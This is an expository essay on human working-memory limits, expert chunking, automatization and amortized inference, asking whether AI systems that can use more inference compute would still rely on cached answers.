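# Working-memory limits, expert skill and whether AI systems need to cache

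## Working memory, practised skill and inference compute

As people become very good at something, they rely less on fresh reasoning and more on the stored results of practice. A chess master usually sees a good move at a glance because the position resembles many they have seen before. If the master needs to reason further, they can take more time when the rules allow it, but they can't add processing capacity. The operator of a chess program can give it ten times the computation for the same move, either by adding processors or by waiting longer. The program then examines more continuations and usually plays better.

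One explanation of human expertise rests on this difference. It holds that people store what they have learned because they think slowly and can hold very little in mind at once, so an AI system that can use more computation when it performs a task has less reason to do the same. Two rival explanations reject that conclusion. Comparing these explanations requires some facts about human memory and thought, and a rough picture of how a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots and coding agents) produces an answer.

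### The size of working memory

Working memory is the small amount of information a person can keep active and use at one time, such as a telephone number between hearing it and dialling it. Psychologists usually measure it in chunks. A chunk is a familiar pattern, stored in long-term memory, that takes up one place in working memory. *Colors, characters, locations, and shapes* (Superbia-Guimarães and Cowan, 2026) gives the example of the letters IBM, which make one chunk for anyone who knows the company and three for anyone who does not. People who know more patterns can therefore hold more information in the same number of chunks.

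The most famous estimate of working-memory capacity is seven chunks, from a 1956 article by the psychologist George Miller. Cowan (2015) remarks in *George Miller's Magical Number of Immediate Memory in Retrospect* that rather little research on the number itself followed for about 40 years. In *The magical number 4 in short-term memory* (2001), Cowan reviewed the evidence, treated Miller's seven as a rough estimate and a rhetorical device, and argued for a real limit of three to five chunks. His 2026 article with Superbia-Guimarães puts the figure at three or four.

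Many such figures come from the visual array task, which Morra, Patella and Muscella (2024) describe in *Modelling Working Memory Capacity*. The experimenter shows N coloured squares briefly, blanks the screen, shows the squares again and asks whether one marked square has changed colour. Suppose the person has kept k of the N squares in mind. If the marked square is among them, the answer is right; if it is not, the person guesses. The proportion of changes that the person detects (hits) and the proportion of unchanged squares that the person recognises as unchanged (correct rejections) then add up to 1 + k/N, which gives

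k = N × (hits + correct rejections − 1).

Someone who sees eight squares, catches 70% of the changes and is right about 75% of the unchanged squares has a k of 8 × 0.45, or 3.6.

Some researchers put the limit higher than four. Morra and colleagues list studies that arrive at five, six or more, including many by Juan Pascual-Leone. He objects that Cowan counts the items in mind but not the attention needed for the procedure that handles them. Cowan replies that Pascual-Leone's tasks show the stimulus long enough for people to rehearse or group what they see. Morra and colleagues tested both ideas. When they showed the squares for five seconds instead of 120 milliseconds, the estimate of k rose, as Cowan would expect. But in Pascual-Leone's task, where people press a different key for each feature they detect in a figure, k was the same for brief and long exposures after adjusting for the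 fewer looks that a brief exposure permits. It was also about one unit higher than in the brief version of the squares task. They conclude that both tasks draw on the same capacity, and that in the squares task one unit of it goes to the operation itself.

An older prediction by Stephen Grossberg offers another way to reconcile the numbers. He predicted that people would remember about seven items with help from long-term memory and about four without it, according to *Real-time learning of predictive recognition categories that chunk sequences of items*.

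Researchers also disagree about what the limit applies to. *Slots* theorists hold that working memory has a fixed number of places, each of which stores an item precisely. *Resource* theorists hold that any number of items can compete for one shared pool, and that each addition makes the others less precise. *Adaptive chunking improves effective working memory capacity* also sets out the resource view. Oberauer (2019), in *Working Memory Capacity Limits Memory for Bindings*, found that people who make more errors on longer word lists mostly confuse one listed word with another, and very rarely produce a word from outside the list. This suggests a shortage of links between words and their places, since memory for the words themselves held up. These disputes change little for the argument about AI, because on any of these accounts a person cannot keep twenty unrelated things accurately in mind,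 however much anyone pays.

### The speed of thought

Zheng and Meister (2024) estimate in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* that human behaviour runs at about 10 bits of information per second, while the senses take in roughly a billion. A bit is the information in one choice between two equally likely options, so Meister explained the rate to The Transmitter as the number of binary decisions a person can make in a second.

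Their leading example is a fast typist. At 120 words per minute, with five characters to a word, the typist produces ten characters per second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives 10 bits per second. Small differences in the force or timing of a keystroke do not count, since they leave the text unchanged. In general the rate is

I = H(A) − H(A|C),

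where H(A) is the uncertainty about what the person will do in the next second and H(A|C) is the uncertainty that remains for an observer who knows the task and everything the person has done so far.

To exclude finger movements from the calculation, Zheng and Meister considered people who solve a Rubik's cube blindfolded. A record-holder inspected the cube for about 5.5 seconds. Identifying one arrangement among all the possible ones takes 65 bits, so he or she took in about 12 bits per second. A champion at memorising shuffled cards reached about 18 bits per second, and a champion at memorising binary digits about 5. Some of their other estimates are much higher, with reading at 28 to 45 and speech at 39, though they note that the figure for speech ignores much of the redundancy in language. They therefore use ten bits per second as an order-of-magnitude estimate, and the gap they want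 to explain is a factor of a hundred million.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the estimate omits the unconscious signals the body uses to stand, walk or recover from a trip, and that including them would give a vastly higher rate. He accepted the figure for conscious tasks. Jiang (2026) argues in *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* that the measure also omits parts of a skill. It captures a practised cube-solver's choices of which face to turn or which learned sequence to use, made only a few times per second, but not the grip, muscle coordination or correction by touch. Jiang adds that the measurements do not show whether a faster internal stream of plans exists.

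Another difficulty here is that many of these numbers come from experts using their expertise. A fast typist relies on the regularities of English and slows down sharply when the text is a string of random letters. So 10 bits per second describes roughly what people achieve after practice, and does not show how much slower they would be without it. Chess provides better evidence that deliberate thought is narrow. Zheng and Meister report from the psychology of the game that even grandmasters consider possible moves one at a time.

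No one knows why thought is so slow, and Zheng and Meister find no proposed explanation convincing. A shortage of neurons seems unlikely to be the reason, because by their count the human prefrontal cortex alone has enough neurons for 5,000 fruit flies.

### Recalling an answer and working one out

Automatization is the process by which a practised task becomes fast and needs little attention. A learner driver has to think about every gear change, but after a year can change gear while holding a conversation. Caching, a term from computing, means storing the result of earlier thought or learning and reusing it instead of working it out again. Most adults have cached the fact that seven eights are 56. Deliberation means working out an answer at the moment of choice, by reasoning or looking ahead, as most people must do to multiply 17 by 24.

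In practice, people combine recall with step-by-step calculation. Anyone who multiplies 17 by 24 mentally uses single-digit products memorised at school, and a chess master checks the move that came to mind by calculating a few replies. *Understanding Human Intelligence through Human Limitations* (Griffiths, 2020) describes how the fastest Rubik's cube solvers memorise between a few dozen and a few hundred sequences of turns, then decide which one fits the current state of the cube. Their solutions take around 50 moves, although 20 would always be enough.

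### How a language model produces an answer

A language model is a neural network whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights using an enormous quantity of text and, in later stages, tasks with scored results. The weights stay fixed in ordinary use. The model handles text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A forward pass is one run of the network from input to output, and it produces one token. The software builds the answer by adding each new token to the text and running the network again. The context window is the text the model can take into account at one time, including instructions, documents and what the model has written so far.

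Inference compute is the computation an AI system uses when it is run, rather than in training. Many models write a chain of thought, which is intermediate text before the answer. Each token of it requires another forward pass, and later passes can use what earlier ones produced, much as a person uses figures jotted down on paper. A user or developer can increase inference compute by letting the chain of thought run longer, or by having the model produce many answers and selecting among them.

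It is a useful first approximation to treat a model's weights as a cache of results already computed in training and its chain of thought as deliberation, but both a forward pass and a chain of thought can involve either recall or new computation. In a single forward pass, with no intermediate text, a model may correctly add two numbers that never appeared together in its training text. In that case, training stored a way of calculating. A chain of thought may reproduce a worked solution from the training text line by line, and then most of the apparent reasoning is recall. Intermediate text alone is therefore weak evidence of how much a system is working out afresh.

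The context window is not a close match for working memory either. It can hold hundreds of thousands of tokens, so it is more like a pile of papers open on a desk than the few things a reader has in mind. How much of that text a model can use together is a separate, empirical question.

### A limit or a cost

The phrase "limited resources" tends to blur two kinds of constraint, and much of the dispute depends on the difference between them. A capacity limit is a bound that nobody can relax, such as the number of chunks a person can hold. The other constraint is the time, energy or money that more deliberation takes, which somebody can choose to spend. Griffiths points out that each person has a single brain of fixed capacity, whereas a computer scientist who is short of time can often add computation.

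People are constrained by time as well as by their mental limits. Rereading a contract takes an hour that the reader could spend on something else. Deadlines add a further constraint, because a chess player with ten seconds left cannot get more time, while the operator of a program can use more processors within the same ten seconds.

AI systems likewise have both capacity limits and costs. *Less is More* (2025) points out that the apparent speed of language models depends on heavy parallel hardware and on training that can last for weeks. The user of a finished model cannot enlarge its network or extend its context window beyond what the developer provides. The developer can do both in the next model by spending more, so the same bound is a capacity limit for the user and a cost for the developer.

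The Rubik's cube shows why it matters which of the two is at work. Griffiths contrasts the human solver's booklet of sequences with the machine's shortest solutions, which he describes as stored in a gigantic lookup table. In practice, the cube has too many arrangements to list, and programs that find shortest solutions combine large stored tables with search. Either way, the machine has far more computation than the person and also stores far more. The cube is only one puzzle, and an unusually tidy one, but in this case plentiful computation did not eliminate caching.

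There are three competing explanations of why experts cache. On the working-memory view, they cache because working memory is small and deliberate thought is slow, so a system that can deliberate more has less need of stored answers. On the amortization view, caching is useful wherever computation takes time or other resources, because a system can do the computation once, during learning, and reuse the result with little further work. On the shared-representation view, capacity limits arise in any network that uses the same internal patterns of activity for several tasks, so AI systems may have such limits too, however much computation is available to them.

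Each view leads to a different prediction about whether machines will share the weaknesses of human experts. A doctor who has seen a hundred cases of influenza may diagnose it again before hearing the one symptom that does not fit. If the working-memory view is right, a diagnostic system should make this kind of mistake less often as its inference compute grows. If the cost view is right, the system should keep answering from stored patterns wherever a case looks routine and further thought is unlikely to be worth the extra computation. The shared-representation view predicts a different problem, difficulty keeping several similar patients apart at once. Griffiths, writing when GPT-3 was new, expected AI systems without human constraints to lack some human traits, and expected those traits to return where the constraints did, but this leaves open which constraint produces which trait.

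The question of whether AI systems need to cache applies to values as well as skills. Money has instrumental value, meaning it is valuable because it serves other ends. Some people who have found it useful for years come to want it for its own sake, which gives it terminal value for them. This change may be a kind of caching, in which people worked out long ago that money is useful and never work it out again. If so, whether a capable AI system would undergo the same change depends partly on why people cache at all.

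## The view that experts cache because working memory is small and thinking is slow

In the 1940s the Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked chess players of different strengths to think aloud while they chose a move. To his surprise, the stronger players found better moves without looking further ahead or examining more continuations than the weaker ones. Gobet (2000), in *Some Shortcomings of Long-Term Working Memory*, recounts that de Groot came to suspect his best players were drawing on a large store of knowledge, which they could recall just by looking at the board. To test the idea, he showed players a position for two to fifteen seconds and asked them to reconstruct it. Masters did far better than weaker players.

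The working-memory view explains this well. A player who cannot think faster or hold more in mind can still store more, so years of practice have to go into doing that. *Less is More* traces the constraint to the brain's energy supply, which limits both working memory and the rate at which neurons fire, so the brain needs economical strategies. It also says that current AI, which can process thousands of texts, has no such constraint.

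### Chunks and templates in chess

William Chase and Herbert Simon took up de Groot's experiment in 1973. They showed chess positions for five seconds to a beginner, a strong club player and a master, and asked each to reconstruct them from memory. The master did much better than the other two with positions from real games. *The Role of Long-Term Working Memory and Template Theory in Contemporary Expertise* (Delaney, 2018) reports that all three were about equally accurate when the pieces were scattered at random. A better general memory would have helped the master with both kinds of position, so the advantage had to come from familiarity with how pieces are arranged in real games.

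In Chase and Simon's explanation, the master looks at the board, and a series of quick perceptual tests (is there a king here, are there pawns in front of it) leads to a matching pattern in long-term memory. A castled king, the rook beside it and the three pawns in front are five separate pieces to a beginner and one chunk to a master. The master then needs to hold only a pointer to each pattern in working memory, and reconstructs the position by following the pointers back and setting down the pieces in each pattern. In Gobet's summary of the theory, experts and novices alike take about eight seconds to learn a new chunk and can hold about seven chunks at once. Five seconds is too short to learn even one, so the master must have known the patterns before the experiment began.

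The arithmetic also works with Cowan's lower estimate of four chunks. A beginner who recognises no patterns holds one piece per chunk and recalls

4 × 1 = 4 pieces.

A master whose chunks contain four or five pieces each recalls

4 × 4 = 16 pieces, or 4 × 5 = 20 pieces.

A random board has few patterns to recognise, so the master's chunks shrink to about one piece again. Gobet reports that masters recall on average 5.5 of 25 pieces from such boards after a brief look. A master with four places in working memory would recall that many if one or two of them held a pair that happened to be familiar.

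Chunks help players choose a move as well as remember the board. Each is linked to moves, plans and judgements that suited the pattern in the past, so recognising the pattern brings a plausible move to mind. This is caching, and it would explain why de Groot's strong players found better moves without searching more.

Chase and Simon tested only three players, but later studies confirmed most of their theory's predictions. Gobet identifies two weaknesses in the theory. First, in 1976 Neil Charness gave players another task between seeing a position and recalling it, and their recall hardly suffered. Pointers in working memory should have disappeared by then, so the players had evidently stored the position in long-term memory, and faster than the theory allows at eight seconds per chunk. Second, if the current position already fills working memory, it is hard to see where a master keeps the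 moves under consideration when thinking ahead.

Gobet and Simon proposed template theory as an answer in 1996. A template is a large chunk with a fixed core of perhaps 12 pieces and slots for the parts that vary. Each slot can hold a single piece, a square or a smaller chunk. A player who recognises the core of a familiar type of position fills the slots with whatever is different this time, and so stores the whole position in long-term memory almost at once. Templates also help explain how masters can recall a real position of 25 pieces almost perfectly after seeing it for five seconds. Four chunks of five pieces hold only 20, whereas the cores of two templates hold 24 and leave two of the four places in working memory free for considering moves.

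Templates have a drawback, though. Delaney cites a 2008 study by Bilalić, McLeod and Gobet in which the templates that masters recognised first could restrict their later thinking about the position. On the working-memory view, masters have to accept this drawback because their working memory is too small and their thinking too slow to analyse every position afresh.

### A memory span of 79 digits

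In *Acquisition of a Memory Skill*, Ericsson, Chase and Faloon (1980) followed one person as he became an expert, whereas chess studies usually begin with people who are already experts. Their subject, SF, was a student with an ordinary memory and a passion for running. In each session he heard random digits at a rate of one per second and tried to repeat them in order. He could repeat seven digits at the start, and 79 after more than 230 hours of practice over about a year and a half.

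SF achieved this mostly by turning groups of three or four digits into running times. For instance, he remembered 3492 as 3 minutes 49.2 seconds, close to the world record for the mile. After about three months of training, the experimenters gave him letters instead of digits, and his span fell back to about six consonants.

If practice had enlarged SF's working memory, the extra room should have been available for letters too. Instead, he had found a way around the limit that worked only for material he could translate into times, ages and the like. Delaney describes a similar case, in which a memory expert named Rajan, who had developed his skill on digits, later learned to memorise lists drawn from ten arbitrary symbols, such as @ and #. He reached a span of 26 symbols after only eight sessions, but he first had to practise turning symbols into digits until he could do it quickly enough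 to use his old methods.

Larger chunks cannot fully explain SF's performance, however. A list of 79 digits, split into groups of at most four, makes at least 20 groups, and nobody can hold 20 chunks in working memory. Chase and Ericsson concluded in 1982 that SF stored the groups in long-term memory and found them again using a *retrieval structure*, a fixed scheme of cues he had learned beforehand. The ancient method of loci works on the same principle. An orator imagines placing each point of a speech in a different room of a familiar house, then recalls the points by walking through the rooms in imagination. Instead of rooms, SF used positions in a hierarchy of groups. He associated each running time with its position as he heard the digits, and went through the positions in order when he repeated them.

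The experiment is very strong evidence of compensation, even though it comes from one person and he took the test with letters early in his training. It shows how people use stored knowledge to get past a capacity limit. But it can't show when they would prefer a stored answer to one they could work out, because no one can work out the random digits in a digit-span test.

### Long-term working memory

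In 1995, Ericsson and Walter Kintsch extended the idea to ordinary readers and to experts who have to reason, such as chess players and doctors. In their theory of long-term working memory, an expert who completes a step of thinking stores the result in episodic long-term memory (memory for particular events, as opposed to general knowledge) and keeps only a cue to it in working memory. The expert uses the cue to retrieve the result when a later step requires it. The cue may belong to a retrieval structure like SF's or come from an association with something the expert already knows. Despite the theory's name, experts in this account acquire a skill of storing information so that they can find it again, not an additional memory system.

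The theory explains why Charness's players could tolerate interruptions. Readers usually can too, though Delaney notes that long, demanding interruptions do some harm, even in chess, where the effect is small but reliable.

Gobet objects to how Ericsson and Kintsch apply their theory to chess. They suppose that a master has a retrieval structure matching the board's 64 squares and attaches each piece to its square. To recall 25 pieces after five seconds, the master would need to store one every 200 milliseconds, whereas the other experts they discuss have at least a second per item. This structure should also work for random positions, but masters recall no more than 70% of the pieces from those even after a minute. If the master stores whole patterns instead, the patterns explain the result and the retrieval structure adds little. Delaney, who is more sympathetic to Ericsson and Kintsch,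 agrees that their theory is a verbal framework whose predictions are sometimes too loose to test, and suggests that psychologists may need both accounts or a new one that replaces them.

What these theories have in common matters more for explaining why people cache than how they differ. Both say that experts get around a small working memory by relying on long-term memory, and that they have to build up the necessary knowledge or skill through practice. Practice at remembering is not enough. Ericsson and a colleague taught a woman who had never played chess to memorise positions in about 50 hours, but what she stored helped her only to put pieces back on a board, not to play. Researchers have directly tested the separate question of how far expertise frees people from differences in working-memory capacity.

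### Griffiths's argument from human limits

These theories are about people and don't cover what a mind without such limits would do. Griffiths took up that question in 2020, arguing that the characteristic features of human intelligence come from three limitations. People have limited time, since even a long life provides less than a million hours of experience. They have limited computation, because each person has one brain, and limited communication, because nobody can copy the contents of one brain into another. Each limitation makes the others worse. For instance, having one brain would matter less if people could join theirs together.

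Griffiths traces people's ability to learn from a few examples to their limited time, since someone who needed thousands of examples to recognise a tiger would not have survived to see them. He traces language, teaching and writing to limited communication. The part of his argument that bears on caching is about limited computation, which leads people to break problems into parts and reuse partial solutions from earlier experience.

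His main example is the subgoal, an intermediate aim such as winning a pawn on the way to winning a chess game. Early AI researchers, who modelled their work on human problem-solving, treated setting subgoals as a central part of intelligence. Griffiths attributes it to limited computation, since a system with enough could plan all the way to the final goal. He repeated the point in February 2026 on the physicist Sean Carroll's podcast Mindscape: "if you had infinite cognitive resources, you would never need to set goals". On his website, Griffiths still gives the 2020 paper as a summary of his laboratory's general approach.

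The claim about infinite resources is hard to dispute, but no real system has them. Claude Shannon estimated in 1950 that there are about 10^120 possible games of chess, far more than any computer could examine. Griffiths also said on Mindscape that a good subgoal is neither too near nor too far away. A system with ten times the computation might therefore do best with more distant subgoals, but it would still need some.

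Griffiths offers programs that play Go as evidence. Experts have found some of the programs' moves alien because they could not identify any goal behind them. He explains that the programs choose moves for a small expected advantage many steps later. But a program can cache without having recognisable subgoals. AlphaGo, which beat one of the best human players, had trained on many human lifetimes' worth of simulated games. It stored the results in neural networks that suggested moves and evaluated positions, and its search depended on these networks.

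Griffiths expresses the general problem in terms of *rational metareasoning*, which means deciding how much and what kind of thinking to do. An agent should choose the computation c that maximises

max over actions a of E[u(x) | a, c] − cost(c),

where u(x) is the value of an outcome x, and the first term is the value the agent can expect from the action that looks best after computation c. A chess player who thinks for another ten minutes may find a better move, but the ten minutes have a cost, and at some point the improvement is no longer worth it. Recalling a stored answer is also a computation in this sense, and usually a very cheap one.

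Griffiths gives a space probe as an example of a machine that shares the human constraints and so might come to share human traits, since it has to act on its own with little power and a slow connection to Earth. Most machines don't face this combination of limits. *Artificial Agency Program* (2026) similarly distinguishes how capable a system is from how far its constraints, such as its memory budget and the pressure on it to save energy, are from human ones. Two systems can perform equally well under very different constraints, so a machine that plays chess as well as a master may not have the master's reasons for storing patterns.

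### From human experts to AI systems

Griffiths draws no conclusion about caching itself. Anyone who wants to draw one from the research on experts would have to argue roughly as follows.

1. People can hold only a few chunks in working memory, and they think slowly.
2. Stored patterns and responses allow experts to perform well in spite of these limits.
3. These limits are the reason why people cache, and without them people would have little reason to do so.
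4. An AI system that can use more inference compute is largely free of these limits.
5. Therefore, such a system has little reason to cache.

The studies of chess players and of SF support premises 1 and 2 well. Premise 4 is open to doubt, since language models may have capacity limits of their own. Premise 3 is the weak point, because caching could relieve a limit without that limit being its only cause. In the same way, a lift spares the knees of people with bad knees, but most passengers have good knees and take it because it is quicker than the stairs.

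A defender of this view could make the weaker claim that these limits are only one of the reasons people cache. That is surely true, but it supports only the weaker conclusion that an AI system without those limits would have one fewer reason to cache. The system might still cache just as much if the other reasons were sufficient.

Experts may also cache because recall is faster than working out an answer. Anyone can find seven times eight by adding sevens, and the running total and count fit easily in working memory, but children still learn the answer by heart because recalling it saves time. The view may already cover this case, since it also mentions slow thinking, but "slow" can mean slow in absolute terms, like the ten bits per second that Zheng and Meister estimate, or merely slower than recall. Fast hardware removes only the absolute slowness. However fast the hardware, a computer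 takes longer to choose a chess move by examining a million continuations than to look up the same move in a table.

In Griffiths's formula, a capacity limit reduces the set of computations the agent can choose from, and cost(c) represents the cost of thinking. More inference compute adds to the set but does not reduce cost(c) to zero, so a stored answer can still be the better choice. The amortization view covers how often the agent must reuse an answer to make storing it worthwhile.

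Griffiths also describes machines that have human traits for other reasons. Systems that serve individual users need to learn from few examples, because new users may give up on a system that takes too long to adapt. They would need to do this however much computation they had. He also suggests that machines as versatile as people would have to reuse routines across tasks, as people do. On Mindscape he mentioned an experiment in which GPT-4 was better at counting the letters in strings of 30 than in strings of 29, because the number 30 is more common on the internet. The model seems to have relied on stored regularities because it was trained to predict text. The experiment is not decisive, since Griffiths was talking about models without later improvements, and a model that spelled the string out step by step might well have counted correctly.

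### What the Rubik's cube shows about storage

Griffiths describes a lookup table that would hold the shortest solution from every position of the Rubik's cube. If the table existed, it would count against the expectation that plentiful computation will replace caching, because a machine using it would only recall stored answers.

But the cube has about 43 quintillion positions (4.3 × 10^19), so storing one byte for each would take 43 million terabytes. Tomas Rokicki, Herbert Kociemba, Morley Davidson and John Dethridge did not need such a table to prove that 20 moves are always enough. They divided the positions into about 2.2 billion sets of 19.5 billion each. Many sets were equivalent by symmetry or covered by others, which left about 56 million to solve. For each position in these sets, their program looked for any solution of 20 moves or fewer, not the shortest one. Each set took about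 20 seconds, so the calculation took about 35 years of processor time, spread over many machines. Mathematicians already knew of a position that requires 20 moves, so the maximum is exactly 20.

Richard Korf's *Finding Optimal Solutions to Rubik's Cube Using Pattern Databases* (1997) describes the first program to find shortest solutions for randomly scrambled cubes. The program uses stored tables to guide its search. One table, for example, gives the smallest number of moves needed to solve the eight corner pieces from each of their 88 million arrangements. The whole cube can't take fewer moves than its corners do. If the program is looking for a solution in 15 moves, has made eight and finds in the table that the corners alone need another nine, it can abandon that line at once. Korf estimated that search time multiplied by memory is roughly constant, so doubling the memory would halve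 the time. He expected the method to become more attractive as memory became cheaper.

It is difficult to infer from human experts whether machines that can grow will need to cache, because whoever can add computation can usually add storage too. More computation makes a stored answer less useful, since the machine can work it out again more quickly, but more storage makes the answer easier to keep. People think slowly, and they also store information slowly, as SF's 230 hours of practice show.

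Copying widens the difference further. A chess master cannot transfer remembered patterns to a student, who has to acquire them through years of play and study. As Griffiths points out, a machine can copy what it has learned directly to another machine. One round of training can therefore supply stored answers to any number of copies. In Griffiths's terms, removing the human limit on computation reduces a machine's need to cache, but removing the limit on communication makes caching far easier. His argument does not show which effect is larger.

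## The view that caching pays wherever computation has a cost

The amortization view takes its name from accounting, where a firm amortizes a patent by spreading its price over the years it uses the patent. Similarly, a stored answer takes less computation per use the more often it is useful. On this view, people would store what they learn even if they could hold any amount in working memory.

To be plausible, this view needs an account of practice in which learners come to use stored answers instead of computing them, even though they never run out of any resource.

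### Memories that race against calculation

In the 1980s most psychologists explained automatization by a limited supply of attention, saying that a task needs less of it with practice. *Toward an Instance Theory of Automatization* (Logan, 1988) explained it without assuming such a limit. Logan argued that beginners are slow because they lack knowledge. They have only a general procedure, such as adding 6 and 3 by counting up from 6. But each time they solve a problem, they also store a separate memory of the problem and its answer, which Logan calls an instance. When they see the same problem again, they start the procedure and the recall of every stored instance at the same time, and whichever finishes first supplies the answer.

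In this theory practice makes people faster although neither the procedure nor the recall of any single instance speeds up. The reason is statistical. Recall times vary, so the more instances a person has, the more likely it is that at least one of them comes back quickly. Logan works this out for several distributions of recall times, of which the exponential is the simplest. If an instance takes μ seconds to recall on average, the chance that it takes longer than t seconds is e^(−t/μ). The chance that all n instances take longer than t, if they are independent, is

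(e^(−t/μ))^n = e^(−nt/μ).

The fastest time among n instances also follows an exponential distribution, with a mean of μ/n. If each instance takes 8 seconds on average, the fastest of two averages 4 seconds, the fastest of eight averages 1 second, and the fastest of 16 averages 0.5 seconds. Going from one instance to eight saves 7 seconds, but adding eight more saves only half a second. Practice has roughly this effect in almost every skill psychologists have measured, with large gains at first and small ones later.

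The learner gradually stops relying on the procedure without deciding to. Suppose the procedure also takes 8 seconds on average, with the same kind of variation. It then finishes before all n instances with probability 1/(n + 1), or one time in 17 when n is 16.

Logan warns that people usually improve more slowly than the exponential version predicts. He gets a better fit from the Weibull, a more flexible distribution for which the fastest of n instances averages μ/n^(1/c), where c describes the distribution's shape. With c = 2, the fastest of 16 instances averages 2 seconds instead of 0.5, but the explanation for the improvement stays the same.

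In one of Logan's experiments, people judged whether equations such as A + 2 = C were true. At first they counted through the alphabet, and each step took 400 to 500 milliseconds. They practised 80 equations from one half of the alphabet, 72 times each, over 12 sessions. By then, adding five took hardly longer than adding two, so they could no longer have been counting. In a 13th session they judged equations from the other half of the alphabet, and each step again took about 400 milliseconds. They had learned the answers to the 80 equations but had barely improved at counting. Speelman and Shadbolt (2018) describe a similar change in a later experiment he ran with a colleague, where people began by counting the dots in pictures they saw many times.

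One result did not fit the theory's claim that people store instances simply by paying attention. Response times for adding five fell abruptly after about 24 trials, and several people reported that they had memorised those equations on purpose because they were the hardest. Logan, who tried the task himself, used his initials to remember G + 5 = L. On the amortization view, we would expect people to make an extra effort to store the answers that took the most work.

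Logan's theory offers another explanation of why experts can do two things at once. An experienced driver may be able to talk while changing gear because changing gear needs less attention. The theory suggests instead that the driver recalls the steps, which a learner has to work out, and that talking may interfere with working them out but not with recalling them. If Logan is right, a second task that interferes with recall could disturb an expert more than a beginner.

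This shows that caching can develop without a capacity limit, but not that it does so in people. Logan takes the speed of the original procedure as given, but counting through the alphabet may be slow partly because people have to keep the letter, the count and the target in mind. If so, a small working memory would still be part of the reason recall is faster.

### Reusing part of an answer

Stored instances help only with problems that recur in the same form, and most questions are merely similar to earlier ones. Computer scientists have a more general method called amortized inference. Inference here means working out how probable something is from what one has observed. *Learning Stochastic Inverses* (Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman, 2013) describes amortized inference as doing computation in advance so that a program can answer a wide range of later questions quickly.

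Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, argued that people do this too. They point out that the usual algorithms for reasoning about probabilities have no memory, so answering the same question twice takes as much computation as answering two different ones. Human vision works differently. Most people struggle to find the dalmatian in a well-known picture of black and white patches, but once they have found it, they see it immediately every time after that.

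To test whether people also reuse parts of their reasoning, Gershman and Goodman told 146 participants that an enemy was trying to bribe the officers in a military hierarchy. The general at the top would defect with a probability of 0.5. Each of the other officers would defect with a probability of 0.7 if their superior did, and 0.3 if their superior stayed loyal. Participants then judged whether a particular officer had defected, given what some of the others had done.

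One question concerned an officer in the middle of the hierarchy with two subordinates. If both subordinates defect, for example, the probability that the officer has defected is

0.7² / (0.7² + 0.3²) = 0.49 / 0.58,

or about 84%. A harder question concerned the general, and anyone who had already judged the officer in the middle could use that judgement as a step towards the answer. Half of the participants got the easier question first and the other half got it last. Gershman and Goodman took each person's answer to the easier question, right or wrong, and calculated what it implied for the harder one. When the easier question had come first, these calculations correlated with the answers people actually gave (r = 0.28). When it came last, there was no reliable correlation. In a second experiment, with 134 participants, people were also quicker to answer the harder question, compared with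 a similar one, if they had already met the easier question.

A correlation of 0.28 is weak, and each person answered only six questions. The experiments are therefore reasonable evidence that people reuse partial results, but they don't show how much of everyday reasoning depends on such reuse.

Gershman and Goodman also consider which results are worth storing. A complex result saves more computation but takes up more memory. Answers to frequent questions are more worth storing than answers to rare ones, and a result that the system can quickly build from simpler stored results doesn't need to be stored. These considerations would apply to any system that needs to economize on both computation and storage, whatever its working-memory capacity.

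Reuse can also lead to errors. *A theory of learning to infer* (Dasgupta, Schulz and colleagues, 2020) argues that people learn ways of answering that suit the questions they usually meet. Changing the mix of questions in an experiment could make people underweight either new evidence or what they already knew. Any estimate of the benefit of caching therefore has to include the errors caused by stored answers that no longer fit.

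### When to plan and when to use a stored value

Research on rats has produced some of the most exact models of this choice. In a typical experiment, psychologists train a hungry rat to press a lever and then collect food from a tray. They then make the food unattractive, by letting the rat eat its fill or by pairing the food with illness, and observe whether the rat still presses. No food arrives during this test, so the rat cannot learn anything new from pressing. Rats press much less after moderate training, but after long training they keep pressing even though they no longer want the food.

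*Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control* (Daw, Niv and Dayan, 2005) attributes the difference to two systems in the brain. One plans by looking ahead, and predicts that pressing the lever will bring food that is now worth little. The other stores a single number for each action in each situation, which estimates the reward that will eventually follow. That number doesn't record what the reward was, so it stays high after the food has lost its appeal.

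In their model, each system also tracks how uncertain its estimates are, and the less uncertain system controls the action. Planning is more certain early in training, because a single new experience immediately changes the estimates for every action that leads up to it, while stored values change only gradually. With long training, the stored values become more certain too, but planning still has an error that grows with every step it looks ahead, since the brain can't follow every possible path. The stored value therefore comes to control the lever press, which is two steps from the food, while planning still controls going to the tray, which is only one step away. Rats do seem to remain more sensitive to the food's value when going to the tray, although Daw and colleagues consider this evidence weaker.

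This model supports the amortization view less than it may seem to. A stored value is chosen over planning because planning is inaccurate, and planning is inaccurate because a complete calculation would take more computation than a brain can supply. Daw and colleagues give this as the true reason for having more than one system. If planning introduced no error of its own, it would always be the more certain system, because it makes better use of the same experience. Someone who holds the working-memory view could accept the whole model and conclude that a machine with enough computation should always plan. Daw and colleagues mention only briefly that a longer search also takes time or calories, which an animal could weigh against the benefit of a better choice.

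Keramati, Dezfouli and Piray (2011), in *Speed/Accuracy Trade-Off between the Habitual and the Goal-Directed Processes*, built a model around that cost. They assume that planning takes time but always finds the true value of an action. Even so, an animal should plan only when

VPI > R × τ.

VPI, the value of perfect information, is how much the animal's choice would improve, on average, if it knew the true value of an action. R is the reward it has recently been earning per second, and τ is the number of seconds planning takes. R × τ is therefore the reward it would miss while planning.

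To see how the rule works, suppose that one action is certain to be worth 10 units. Another has a stored value of 8 but is really worth either 5 or 11, with equal probability. If planning reveals a 5, the animal chooses the first action, as it would have without planning. If it reveals an 11, the animal switches and gains 1 unit. Planning is therefore worth 0.5 units on average. If planning takes two seconds, it is worthwhile for an animal that has been getting 0.1 units per second, which misses 0.2 units, but not for one that has been getting 1 unit per second, which misses 2. With more training, the animal may learn that the second action is worth between 7 and 9. Planning could then no longer change its choice, so it would not be worth even a fraction of a second.

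Keramati and colleagues simulated the experiment with the lever. After 40 training trials, the simulated rat was still planning, and it changed its behaviour as soon as the food lost its value. After 240 trials, it was relying on stored values and kept pressing. Since no food arrived during the test, its average reward gradually fell, so it gave up less reward by taking time to plan, and eventually it began to plan again. Real rats pause at the junction of a maze and look from one path to the other before choosing, and they do this much less after long training, which is some direct evidence that planning takes time.

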